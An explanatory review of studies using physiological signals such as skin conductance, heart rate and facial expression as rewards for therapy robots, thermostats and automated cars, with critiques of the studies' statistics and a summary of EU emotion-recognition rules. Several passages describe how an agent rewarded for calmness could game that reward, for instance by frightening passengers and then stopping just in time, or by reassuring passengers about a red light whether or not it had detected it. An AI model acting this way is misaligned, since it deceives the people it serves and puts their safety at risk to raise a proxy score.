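Observers of autistic children also disagree with each other. Medical Device Network, a trade publication, puts the usual correlation between observers' ratings of engagement at 50% to 55%. If each observer's ratings reflect the child's real engagement plus independent errors, one observer's ratings correlate with real engagement at about √0.55, or 0.74, and a model that copied this observer perfectly would do no better. Averaging three observers' ratings would raise the figure to about 0.89. Adding observers costs much less than adding sensors, although it doesn't remove errors that all observers share.

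A therapist who watches a child miss five shots in a row may rate the child's liking as low because of the misses. A program that only tracked the score might predict that rating as well as one that also used bodily signals. Welch and colleagues list both the child's performance and bodily signals among the data behind their models. Their 2009 abstract reports that accuracy improved as they added more bodily signals, which suggests that the signals contribute something, but comparison with a model based on the score alone would test this more clearly.

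The group next looked for bodily responses to social situations. Seven autistic and seven non-autistic teenagers listened to virtual characters who stood about half a metre or 1.4 metres away and varied how much they looked at the listener. On a nine-point scale, the therapist rated the autistic group slightly more anxious (4.9 against 4.4) and slightly less engaged (4.7 against 5.1). The researchers tested 53 bodily measures and counted a change as significant at 90% confidence. At that threshold, about five of the 53 would pass by chance in any one comparison, so the results are weak evidence for a distinctive bodily pattern.

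Later studies also used bodily signals to measure feelings. Bian, Wade and colleagues (2015), in *Physiology-based Affect Recognition During Driving in Virtual Environment for Autism Intervention*, recorded eight channels of these signals while autistic teenagers practised driving in virtual reality. Welch, Pennington and colleagues (2023), in *Using Physiological Signals and Machine Learning Algorithms to Measure Attentiveness*, studied two autistic children during social-skills lessons with a robot. Neither study repeated the basketball experiment with more participants, and its main result still comes from six people.

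### A robot meant to lower players' stress

Cruz-Maya and Tapus (2018), in *Adapting Robot Behavior using Regulatory Focus Theory*, trained a robot with 24 people playing a game and tested it with 11 others. Regulatory focus theory distinguishes people who are motivated to pursue gains (promotion focus) from those who are motivated to avoid losses (prevention focus). The training group had 12 people of each type, and the test groups had six and five members.

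The robot used Q-learning with three kinds of information: the player's regulatory focus, stress detected from the player's bodily state, and performance in the game. Regulatory focus hardly changes during a game, so the robot probably used it to describe the player. Stress and performance can change after each robot action, which makes them suitable for a reward.

Cruz-Maya and Tapus report that the trained robot reduced stress and was more persuasive, but 11 people is a small sample for such a claim. If stress were equally likely to rise or fall in each person, it would still fall in at least eight of the 11 about 11% of the time. It would have to fall in at least ten to pass the usual 5% test, which counts changes in either direction. Players may also relax or habituate as a game becomes familiar, so a fall in stress is evidence that the robot's learning helped only if stress falls less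 with an untrained robot over the same period.

The spider agent was limited because it started each session untrained. The robot avoids this by training on other people, so it can make its mistakes with the first 24 players. However, it treats the next player as a typical member of one of two groups, so it works well only if people in a group find the same things stressful.

### Robots that adapt by fixed rules

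Many machines respond to the body without learning from it. One industrial robot from 2024 slows its arm when the worker is within reach or when widened pupils, a sign of arousal, suggest that the worker is tense. The engineers choose this rule in advance. The robot receives no reward, and nothing that happens afterwards changes the rule.

Pupils widen in dim light as well as with arousal, so if someone turns off half the lamps in a workshop, a fixed rule that slows a robot arm when the user's pupils widen may slow it all afternoon. A learning agent could in principle discover that slowing down doesn't make the pupils shrink, but only by trying higher speeds next to a person. Because the arm can injure someone, moving too slowly is usually a better failure than moving too fast, and engineers can test a fixed rule thoroughly before anyone stands beside the arm. A fixed rule also can't learn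 unintended ways to earn reward, such as boring the user.

Stress-aware motion planning is closer to an arousal reward. A planning program compares possible paths for the robot arm and penalizes those likely to cause stress, for instance because they pass near the worker's head. The penalty looks like a negative reward in the formula, but the planner calculates the best path from an existing model and doesn't learn from the results. If the model wrongly predicts that every worker dislikes fast movements, the planner will keep avoiding them until someone corrects the model.

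Adapting to a user's body can help even without learning or continuous sensing. *Breathe with Me* (2025) describes earlier work in which people felt a vibrating pulse from a robot, set to their own resting heart rate, which was measured once. The recorded pulse didn't follow their live heartbeat, but it made the robot seem more lifelike and helped people regulate their emotions.

### Rewards from faces, laughter and touch

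Most social robots that learn from people's reactions use signals anyone in the room can see or hear. *Reinforcement Learning Approaches in Social Robotics* (2020) lists many examples. A Nao, a small humanoid robot, learned from its teacher's facial expressions, and a Reeti, which has an expressive plastic face, learned from smiles and laughter. The reward for Tega, a furry robot for children, was a weighted sum of the child's engagement and the positive feeling shown in the child's face. Robovie II adjusted its behaviour to people's signs of discomfort.

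*The EMPATHIC Framework for Task Learning from Implicit Human Feedback* (2020) describes a model that maps facial features directly to reward values without first labeling an emotion, so the designer doesn't have to decide whether a raised eyebrow means surprise or doubt. The standard for the model's output is how well the agent's actions went, which is closer to what a reward must measure than any emotion label is.

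A robot can detect smiles and laughter without electrodes, and facial muscles were the best sign of valence in the picture experiments. But some people keep a straight face in company. Movement and gaze can also be ambiguous, since a person may step back from a robot out of fear or to see it better. Heart and skin signals remain available when the face is still, turned away or hard to interpret, which is why the Vanderbilt team used them.

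In an experiment reported in *Tactile interaction with social robots influences attitudes and behaviour* (2024), average skin conductance was higher when people touched a robot gently than when they took it on their lap, didn't touch it or had no robot with them. Yet people described the robot as comforting and encouraging during gentle touch, and the paper's stress results pointed to less stress. A robot rewarded only for lowering skin conductance would therefore learn to discourage touch that people found comforting.

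The paper interprets the rise as an emotional response that only gentle touch produces. That may be right, but skin conductance was no different when people held the robot on their laps than when they had no robot, which is odd if closeness to the robot causes the emotion. Attention to a delicate action could also explain the difference.

### A room temperature controller trained in simulation

Heat affects skin conductance, which makes it unreliable as a measure of fear but useful to a room controller, which needs to measure the body's response to heat. The readings can also be checked against people's own reports of whether they want the room cooler, warmer or unchanged. These reports indicate which way to adjust the temperature, which no arousal reading does.

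In *From Thermal Preference Prediction to Adaptive Thermal Intervention*, Ihianle, Manu and colleagues (2026) used a public dataset of 14 people who wore sensors during everyday life and reported their thermal preference. The researchers trained a model for each person on heart rate, skin temperature at the wrist and ankle, and air temperature near the body. Some versions also included the weather over the previous one or eight hours. They used the first 80% of each person's data to train and select the model, and the last 20% to test it.

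The model gives a probability for each of the three votes. The reward for a learning controller is

$$R=w_c\,p_{\text{neutral}}-w_a\,|a|-w_s\,s-w_e\,E$$

where $p_{\text{neutral}}$ is the predicted probability, after the controller has acted, that the person wants no further change. The action $a$ is a whole number from −5 (much cooler) to +5 (much warmer), $s$ is 1 if the action differs from the previous one and 0 otherwise, and $E$ stands for energy use. The four weights $w$ set how much each part counts. The body therefore enters the reward only through a prediction of what the person would ask for.

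This study simulated heating and cooling rather than changing the temperature of any room, because its dataset contains no thermostat settings or heating records. The researchers adjusted the recorded conditions to reflect each action, then used the person's model to make a new prediction. They state that the actions are stand-ins for real interventions. The simulation also assumes that the model's associations hold when the controller causes a change. For example, a person whose wrist was cool when they voted "no change" may have chosen to sit by an open window, and might object if a machine produced the same coolness.

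### How well the signals predicted the votes

The models' average accuracy of about 70% sounds useful, but people usually voted for no change. Cohen's kappa corrects for this:

$$\kappa=\frac{p_o-p_e}{1-p_e}$$

where $p_o$ is the observed agreement between predictions and votes and $p_e$ the agreement expected by chance, given how often each answer occurs. Perfect agreement gives 1, and a model that always gives the same answer gets 0, however often it is right. The table shows five of the 14 people, with models that used only the wearable sensors.

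| Participant | Accuracy | Kappa |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 1 | 68% | 0.36 |
| 2 | 39% | −0.05 |
| 4 | 93% | 0.00 |
| 5 | 85% | 0.38 |
| 8 | 89% | 0.00 |

Kappa, which measures agreement beyond chance, averaged about 0.14 across the 14 participants. Participant 4's model had the highest accuracy but no agreement beyond chance, while Participant 1's model was far less accurate but had learned more.

Adding weather data to the wearable data improved the predictions little. Ihianle and colleagues conclude that the bodily signals already capture much of the predictive information, but the comparison doesn't support this because both versions include the wearable data. A third version without the wearable data would be needed to show what the bodily signals contribute. The results for the controllers are a rough substitute, and the table gives them for the models that included one hour of weather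 data.

| Controller | Predicted comfort | Steps with no change | Agreement with votes | Balanced agreement |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Contextual bandit | 0.70 | 82% | 62% | 37% |
| Q-learning | 0.67 | 98% | 69% | 33% |
| Deep Q-network | 0.68 | 39% | 44% | 46% |

A contextual bandit considers only the immediate reward of each action. Balanced agreement is the average of the agreement rates for "cooler", "no change" and "warmer", so a controller that never acts scores 33%. The Q-learning controller almost never acted, yet it matched 69% of the votes. Always predicting "no change" must therefore be right about 67% to 71% of the time, which is no less accurate than the sensor-based personal models.

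The best controller also depends on whether it is judged by reward or by votes. The bandit had the highest reward and predicted comfort, while the deep Q-network had the highest balanced agreement with the votes. Votes are an imperfect test, since a controller that has already cooled a room need not cool it again when the recorded person votes for "cooler". But predicted comfort is a weaker test, because the model that calculates it also supplied the reward.

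The study's energy comparison is doubtful for another reason. The published average intervention for Q-learning, which seems the most efficient method, is 2.6 steps. But if 97.8% of its actions were zero and none exceeded five, the average can't be more than 0.11. The published average may cover only the times when the controller acted, in which case dividing comfort by it doesn't give comfort per unit of total intervention.

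### What a signal adds to asking

The main remedy for ambiguous arousal signals is to train models on people's own reports of how they feel, and the basketball and temperature studies tested this under very different conditions. Models of individual children predicted liking well enough to steer the basketball robot, but models of individual adults in the temperature study did barely better than guessing that nothing needed to change. The Vanderbilt team deliberately produced a wide range of feelings in the basketball study by making the games too easy or too hard. People in the temperature study were at home or at work and had mostly arranged to be comfortable, so their models had less to learn from.

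Self-reports can't supply information that the signals lack, so a model's success may depend on the setting, as in the earlier spider clinic example. A bored Pong player probably has low arousal and isn't enjoying the game much, so higher arousal may go with greater enjoyment throughout the game. The same model could fail with a child who loves reading quietly, because the child's arousal may be low even when enjoyment is high.

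A model trained on a person's own answers is also, at best, a substitute for those answers. It is useful when answers are slow, tiring or impossible to get. For example, a basketball robot that asked "did you like that?" after every throw would spoil the game, but a model trained on a few answers can predict the rest.

The case for using bodily signals seems strongest for people who can't report their feelings, but these people can't label the model's training data either. Observers have to label it for them, so the model also learns the observers' mistakes. Researchers could check the model against what the person freely chooses, such as which game a child returns to, because these choices don't depend on anyone's reading of the child's face.

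A robot could also use arousal signals to decide when to ask users how they feel. It would ask only when arousal changes, and would learn from the answer whether the feeling was pleasant or unpleasant. In the earlier invented example, alarm caused 19% of the rises in skin conductance, so the robot would ask about five times for every case of alarm it found. Users may tolerate that many questions from a robot that assists a nurse but find them annoying from a thermostat.

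A fair test would give three controllers the same number of answers from the person. The first would repeat the person's last answer until the next one arrived, the second would also use the time, the weather or the game score, and the third would add the bodily signals. Only the difference in performance between the second and third would measure what the sensors contribute.

### Consent and involuntary disclosure

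None of the participants in the Vanderbilt studies objected to wearing the sensors. Welch and colleagues cite similar experience with children in a game-like setting, and expect wireless sensors in clothing to be even less restrictive. But comfort is only part of consent, because a child who doesn't mind an electrode may not know that it lets an adult estimate how anxious they are.

A person pressing a button chooses what to tell a robot and when, but people have little control over their sweat glands and can't easily keep a reaction private. This lack of control makes bodily signals appealing for children whose facial expressions are hard to read, but it also makes it harder for those children to hide their feelings. A less visible sensor makes this worse, because the wearer may forget about it.

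The agent's behaviour can reveal the signal to other people as well. If a hoop moves closer whenever a player becomes anxious, everyone in the gym can learn to read the player's anxiety from the hoop. An office heater that responds to one worker's heart rate can reveal it in the same way, though to fewer people. Encrypting the recordings doesn't prevent this, because people can infer the signal from how the device adapts.

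Designers can reduce the exposure of users' bodily data by calculating the reward on the device and then deleting the recording, and by offering a version of the game or heater that works without sensors. Users also need a simple way to withdraw, such as a stop button. A robot should not infer from a calm pulse that a child wants to continue.

### The European ban on inferring emotions at work and in education

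The European Union's AI Act of 2024 prohibits AI systems that infer people's emotions in workplaces and educational institutions, except for medical or safety reasons. The ban took effect in February 2025, and European Commission guidelines from the same month limit it to inferences from biometric data, which include data about physiological characteristics. A program that guesses a worker's mood from the wording of an email is therefore not covered. The Act's preamble justifies the concern partly by the low specificity of such systems, a weakness that arousal rewards share.

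The preamble lists happiness, anger, excitement and satisfaction among its examples of emotions. It excludes physical states such as pain and fatigue, and gives the example of systems that detect tiredness in pilots or drivers to prevent accidents. Stress is in neither list. The guidelines, which do not bind courts, exclude general monitoring of stress at work from the safety exception and also interpret the medical exception narrowly.

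An industrial robot that estimates a worker's fatigue would therefore fall outside the ban, while one that estimates stress to make the job more pleasant would probably fall under it. Engineers could argue for the safety exception if the stress estimate were necessary to prevent injuries, but they would have to explain why measuring the worker's distance from the arm wasn't enough. A robot that slows only by distance infers no emotion, so it needs no exception.

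The ban would apply to the Vanderbilt robot if a European school used it in lessons, because it predicts liking and anxiety. Therapy in a clinic is a different setting, and the Act exempts systems built solely for scientific research. The temperature controller would probably be lawful in an office, because it predicts whether someone wants a cooler room, which is not really an emotion. If the employer used the same heart-rate data to estimate staff stress, the new use would need its own justification.

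Consent does not lift the Act's ban on emotion recognition at work and in education. The preamble cites the imbalance of power between employer and employee, or school and pupil, which makes it hard to refuse a sensor. Elsewhere, the Act generally classes emotion recognition as high-risk and requires those who use it to inform the people affected.

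## Stress measurements of drivers and passengers

Several research groups have recorded the skin, heart, eyes and faces of people in real and simulated cars. They trained no agents, but their results help to show whether a passenger's arousal could reward an automated driver. That depends partly on whether the reward is meant to reduce discomfort or danger, because a passenger can be uneasy in a safe car or relaxed in one that is about to hit something.

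### Drivers on a fixed route through Boston

Healey and Picard (2005), in *Detecting Stress During Real-World Driving Tasks Using Physiological Sensors*, had people drive a set route of more than 20 miles in and around Boston. Drivers sat in the parked car with their eyes closed for 15 minutes before and after each drive. The route followed a busy main street with cyclists and jaywalkers, crossed a bridge to a highway, and returned down the same street. Sensors recorded the heart's electrical activity, muscle activity in the left shoulder, breathing, and skin conductance on the left hand and foot.

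Healey and Picard labelled the rest periods as low stress, highway driving as medium and city driving as high. In a questionnaire afterwards, drivers ranked the three in the same order. A classifier used 22 measures from the sensors to assign five-minute segments to the three levels. It classified 109 of 112 segments correctly, for a reported accuracy of 97.4%. All three mistakes confused highway with city driving.

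This accuracy may not carry over to new drivers. The 27 original drives came from nine people, three of whom drove seven times each. Healey and Picard classified each segment with a model trained on all the others, including segments from the same person and usually the same day.

The labels are a bigger problem if the classifier is used as a reward. Labelling stress by road type can show that a person's body behaves differently in city traffic, on a highway and at rest. But people also move and concentrate by different amounts in these conditions, so the classifier could have scored well by detecting the effort of steering. Each five-minute segment has only one label, so the labels can't show whether the signals rise at a near miss. A car could work out the same labels from a map. An agent rewarded for keeping this classifier's output low would learn to choose highways, without necessarily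 driving any better in the city.

One driver needed a toilet during the final rest period and was visibly agitated, although that period was labelled low stress. To capture such moments, Healey and Picard analysed 16 drives in more detail. Two coders went through the videos second by second and counted signs of stress, such as stops, turns, bumps, head movements and changes of gaze. Healey and Picard smoothed these counts over 100 seconds and compared them with the signals.

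On average, skin conductance correlated best with the counts, followed by heart rate variability (HRV) and heart rate. In every drive, at least one heart or skin measure reached a correlation of 0.49, but which measure did so varied, and skin conductance correlated poorly in two of the 16 drives. The designers of a live system would have to know in advance which signal to use for each driver. Many of the counted events were the driver's own movements, so part of the correlation may again reflect effort.

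Asking drivers what they found stressful gives labels closer to what they felt. *SmartCar* (Healey and Picard, 2000) had earlier used questionnaires to sort fifteen events on a route into four stress levels. The public recordings from the Boston study, released as *Stress Recognition in Automobile Drivers* (Healey, 2008), do not include the stress ratings, so anyone training a stress detector on them has little except road type to use as a label.

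Healey and Picard considered all of the signals too slow for controlling the car and expected a lag of one to three minutes in assessing the driver's state. They instead suggested uses such as sending phone calls to voicemail while the driver is stressed.

### Passengers approaching a truck

Passengers don't steer, so they move much less than drivers, and they are the people whose arousal an automated car would measure. Beggiato, Hartwich and Krems (2018), in *Using Smartbands, Pupillometry and Body Motion to Detect Discomfort in Automated Driving*, put 40 people aged 25 to 84 in a simulator that did not move. The simulated car drove itself at 100 km/h towards a truck travelling at 80 km/h. The car braked only when it was 9 metres from the truck and came within 4.2 metres of it.

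Each person experienced six of these approaches, three in each of two sessions about two months apart. They pressed a hand lever whenever they felt uncomfortable. The researchers compared the signals during each press with those from the ten seconds before and after it.

| Signal | Expected during discomfort | Observed |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Heart rate | Rise | Fall |
| Heart rate variability | Fall | Fall |
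| Skin conductance level | Rise | No effect |
| Pupil diameter | Rise | Rise |
| Blinking | Fall | Fall |
| Upper body | Moves back | Moved back |

The fall in heart rate surprised the researchers, but it is consistent with the picture experiments, in which people's hearts slowed when they could only watch a threat. A driver's heart tends to speed up before the driver brakes or swerves, so a reward model trained on drivers' heart rates could misclassify a frightened passenger as calm.

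People pressed the lever for only about eight seconds on average, so skin conductance level had little time to change. Missing data do not explain the result, because the wristband supplied usable skin conductance for 203 of the 208 presses. *Personalized Driver Stress Detection with Multi-task Neural Networks using Physiological Signals* (2017) recommends skin conductance and heart rate because wrist sensors can record them reliably, but reliable recordings can still contain little information about discomfort.

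The same project, KomfoPilot, continued with *Physiological correlates of discomfort in automated driving* (2019), in which 40 people took three automated trips. *Facial Emotion Recognition does not detect feeling unsafe in automated driving* (van Elburg, Gkentsidis and colleagues, 2025) summarizes the project and reports that bodily signals detected events that caused moderate to high discomfort, such as a close approach or a fast vehicle coming from the right, but missed situations that developed slowly or lasted a long time. Skin conductance results were inconclusive and depended on where the electrodes were.

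### Passengers in moving cars

Skin conductance did better in real vehicles. In *Passenger Response to Driving Style in an Autonomous Vehicle*, Dillen (2019) varied how a real automated car drove through four kinds of event, including how closely it followed the vehicle ahead. Twenty passengers rated their comfort and anxiety while sensors recorded skin conductance, heart rate and eye movements. A vehicle in front raised all the bodily responses, especially when it was close, and strengthened the effects of acceleration and jerk. Events where the car stopped caused stronger responses than events where it kept moving. Skin conductance significantly predicted reported comfort and anxiety, but a link that is significant across a group can be too weak to judge how one passenger feels at a given moment.

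In *Perceived Comfort and Safety in Automated Driving based on Physiological Signals*, 32 passengers rode repeated laps of a test track while a hidden human driver alternated between driving styles. The measures most strongly related to driving style were the size of the largest brief skin conductance response and the number of such responses. KomfoPilot's null result was for the slow-moving level of skin conductance. The brief responses are probably the better signal for rewarding or penalising single manoeuvres.

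The cars' movement may also explain part of the difference, since the simulator in the truck experiment did not move. Hard braking throws a passenger forward, which could trigger a skin response even in someone who feels safe.

### Faces that stay neutral

Since facial muscles were the best sign of valence in the picture experiments, a camera might help detect whether an aroused passenger is enjoying the ride. Van Elburg and colleagues tested this with 32 people in a simulator on a moving platform. The simulator reproduced the motion of a real car taking a bend and braking for a stop sign, driven in either a calm or a dynamic style. In half the runs, a pedestrian crossed in front of the car. Passengers rated their comfort throughout by turning a knob from 0 to 10.

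Comfort fell during the bend and the braking, and fell further with the dynamic style. The pedestrian made no significant difference in the calm style but doubled the drop in the dynamic one, although the car braked in exactly the same way with and without the pedestrian. People seem to have reacted to what would happen if the braking failed, which an accelerometer can't measure.

Their faces showed very little of this. Van Elburg and colleagues ran expression-recognition software on videos from the dynamic runs with the pedestrian, and had usable videos of 24 people. Fifteen stayed neutral throughout. Eight of the other nine looked mainly happy, typically after the pedestrian had crossed, and fear was never the dominant expression. The software sometimes mistakes fear for sadness or surprise, but the researchers also watched the videos and found no reactions it had missed.

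The smiles probably expressed relief. A reward for smiling could therefore teach a car to frighten its passengers and then stop just in time. Smile-based rewards like that of Zadok and colleagues carry this risk, although their car drove without passengers. Electrodes on the face, as in the picture experiments, can detect muscle activity too slight for a camera to record, but few passengers would agree to wear them.

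Skin conductance was more informative than faces. A classifier using the timing and size of the largest response in each run distinguished calm from dynamic drives 74.3% of the time, compared with about 50% for guessing. The researchers also trained a neural network to predict the comfort ratings from five seconds of data. They counted a prediction as correct if it was within 1 point of a middling rating or 2 points of an extreme one.

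| Data used | Average error, in points | Correct predictions |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Car's acceleration | 1.33 | 62.9% |
| Skin conductance | 1.66 | 55.5% |
| Both | 1.35 | 65.1% |

Motion sensors on the car predicted passengers' comfort better than electrodes on their fingers, and adding the electrode data to the motion data improved the predictions very little. The test gave the motion sensors an advantage, because every run in the same driving style had the same accelerations and the network could learn which ratings usually went with them. The gap might be smaller on varied roads. Still, a designer who wants a more comfortable ride has good reason to try penalising harsh acceleration before putting sensors on passengers.

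### Movement, loose sensors and missing baselines

Even in the laboratory, van Elburg and colleagues excluded six of the 32 participants from the skin conductance analysis. These participants' readings had dropped below 1 µS, probably because the finger straps were too loose. The electrodes were on the hand that did not turn the knob, so more data would presumably be lost from people who eat, use a phone or hold a child during the ride. Healey and Picard lost one of their 27 drives when an electrode fell off the driver's hand and another because the heart signal was too noisy.

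A test with a hand-held robot gives more detailed figures for pulse sensing. Datta and Frederiksen (2026) built an optical pulse sensor into a small robot designed to calm anxious children (*Feasibility of Embedded Photoplethysmography Sensing in Short-Duration Tactile Interactions With Pocket-Sized Robots*). Twenty-six people, mostly in their twenties, held the robot for two minutes, keeping still for the first and last 40 seconds and pressing its buttons in between. Each also wore a commercial optical heart-rate sensor for comparison.

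A filter discarded 41.8% of the robot's readings because of movement. Button-pressing took up a third of the session, so if the readings were evenly spread, at least a fifth of the discarded ones came from periods when people were trying to hold still. Filtering and smoothing reduced the average error in heart rate from 29.1% to 22.7%. At a true rate of 80 beats a minute, the remaining error is about 18 beats. The correlation with the reference sensor was only about 0.25.

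Datta and Frederiksen also sorted the remaining readings into low, medium and high heart rates. The robot chose the right category 48% of the time, compared with 46% for always answering "medium". When the heart rate was high, the robot classed it as low in 37.6% of cases, probably because squeezing the robot briefly blocked the blood flow. This error is especially bad for an arousal reward, since a person who tightens their grip in fear could appear calm. A pulse sensor in an armrest or steering wheel might have the same fault.

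The robot's average over all readings was within 5 beats a minute of the reference, so the sensor may be useful for slow trends. Datta and Frederiksen estimate that it must measure for more than 34 seconds to give a reliable value, which is longer than the discomfort of approaching the truck lasted (about eight seconds).

A car on the road also lacks a good baseline for its passengers' arousal. Healey and Picard's drivers rested for 15 minutes before each drive, but a taxi passenger may have just run through the rain. As the passenger cools down and recovers, their arousal falls, and the car would receive a rising reward for calmness however it drove. Sun through a window or a change in the heating would shift skin conductance too.

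Radhakrishnan, Merat and Louw (2020), in *Measuring Drivers' Physiological Response to Different Vehicle Controllers in Highly Automated Driving*, compared 24 people's responses under four automated controllers with their responses when driving manually. Each person's manual drive serves as their own baseline, but manual driving takes effort and movement, so differences from that baseline do not reflect comfort alone.

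### How many false alarms to expect

The clearest responses follow sudden, brief events, such as a stop or a close approach to another vehicle. We can roughly estimate the false alarms in detecting such events from the 74.3% accuracy for telling calm drives from dynamic ones. Half the drives in that experiment were dynamic, but harsh manoeuvres are rare on most journeys. The table assumes that a detector is right 74.3% of the time for both gentle and harsh manoeuvres.

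| Share of manoeuvres that are harsh | Share of alarms that are correct | False alarms per correct alarm |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 50% | 74% | 0.3 |
| 20% | 42% | 1.4 |
| 5% | 13% | 6.6 |
| 1% | 3% | 34 |

If one manoeuvre in 20 is harsh, the car would receive between six and seven undeserved penalties for each deserved one. If the errors were spread equally, the formula used for the basketball robot implies that the difference in average reward between gentle and harsh manoeuvres would shrink to about half its true size. The agent would then need roughly four times as many rides.

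In a car, though, the errors would probably not be spread evenly. Van Elburg and colleagues note that skin conductance responds similarly to feeling unsafe, motion sickness and mental workload. If winding roads make passengers sick, the agent will learn to avoid them, however safely it drives there.

Combining many passengers' responses would reduce the effect of the random errors. If 100 people rode through the same junction, the detector would raise an alarm for about 74 of them after harsh braking and 26 after gentle braking, a difference far too large to be due to chance. Healey and Picard similarly suggested that city planners could combine drivers' stress records to find trouble spots. But averaging doesn't correct mistakes that most passengers make.

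### Calm passengers in dangerous cars

A passenger reacts to the danger they notice, which may be more or less than the real danger. In the truck experiment, people did not press the lever at all in 32 of the 240 approaches, although the car came equally close every time.

In *Long-Term One-Year Stability of Discomfort Perception in Automated Driving* (Beggiato, Hollander and colleagues, 2026), 28 people rode in a simulator twice, a year apart. In the first session, the car came within 9.2 metres of a truck, and four people never reported discomfort. In the second, it came within 2.7 metres, less than a second from contact, and one of those four again reported none. The study measured discomfort by lever presses rather than bodily recordings, so some passengers who reported none may still have been aroused.

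People who reported more discomfort in the first session generally did so again a year later, with correlations of 0.82 between the two truck drives and 0.71 between two drives through a simulated city. Of the personal characteristics measured, trust in automated cars before the first ride was most strongly linked to low discomfort. If arousal follows the same pattern, a car rewarded for keeping passengers calm would receive more reward with trusting passengers than with wary ones, even if it drove the same way. It could then learn from trusting passengers that following a truck closely is acceptable. Van Elburg and colleagues excluded the data of one participant who commented that it was normal for a car to "nudge" a pedestrian.

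Discomfort can also be high when the car is driving correctly. In the city drives, approaching a red traffic light caused some of the highest discomfort, though the car was going to stop. Beggiato and colleagues attribute this to uncertainty about whether the car had detected the light, and suggest that the car tell passengers what it has detected and what it will do. Accurate messages would help, but an agent rewarded for keeping passengers calm, and free to choose its messages, would have the same incentive to reassure them whether or not it had detected the light.

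Passengers can't react to dangers they don't notice, such as worn brakes or ice that looks like a wet road. A car with a sleeping passenger would probably receive nearly the full reward for calmness however it drove. The task reward should therefore include distance to other road users, time to collision and crashes, with enough weight that calmness can't outweigh them. The arousal reward could then help the car choose between safe manoeuvres, such as two ways of braking that both stop well short of a pedestrian.
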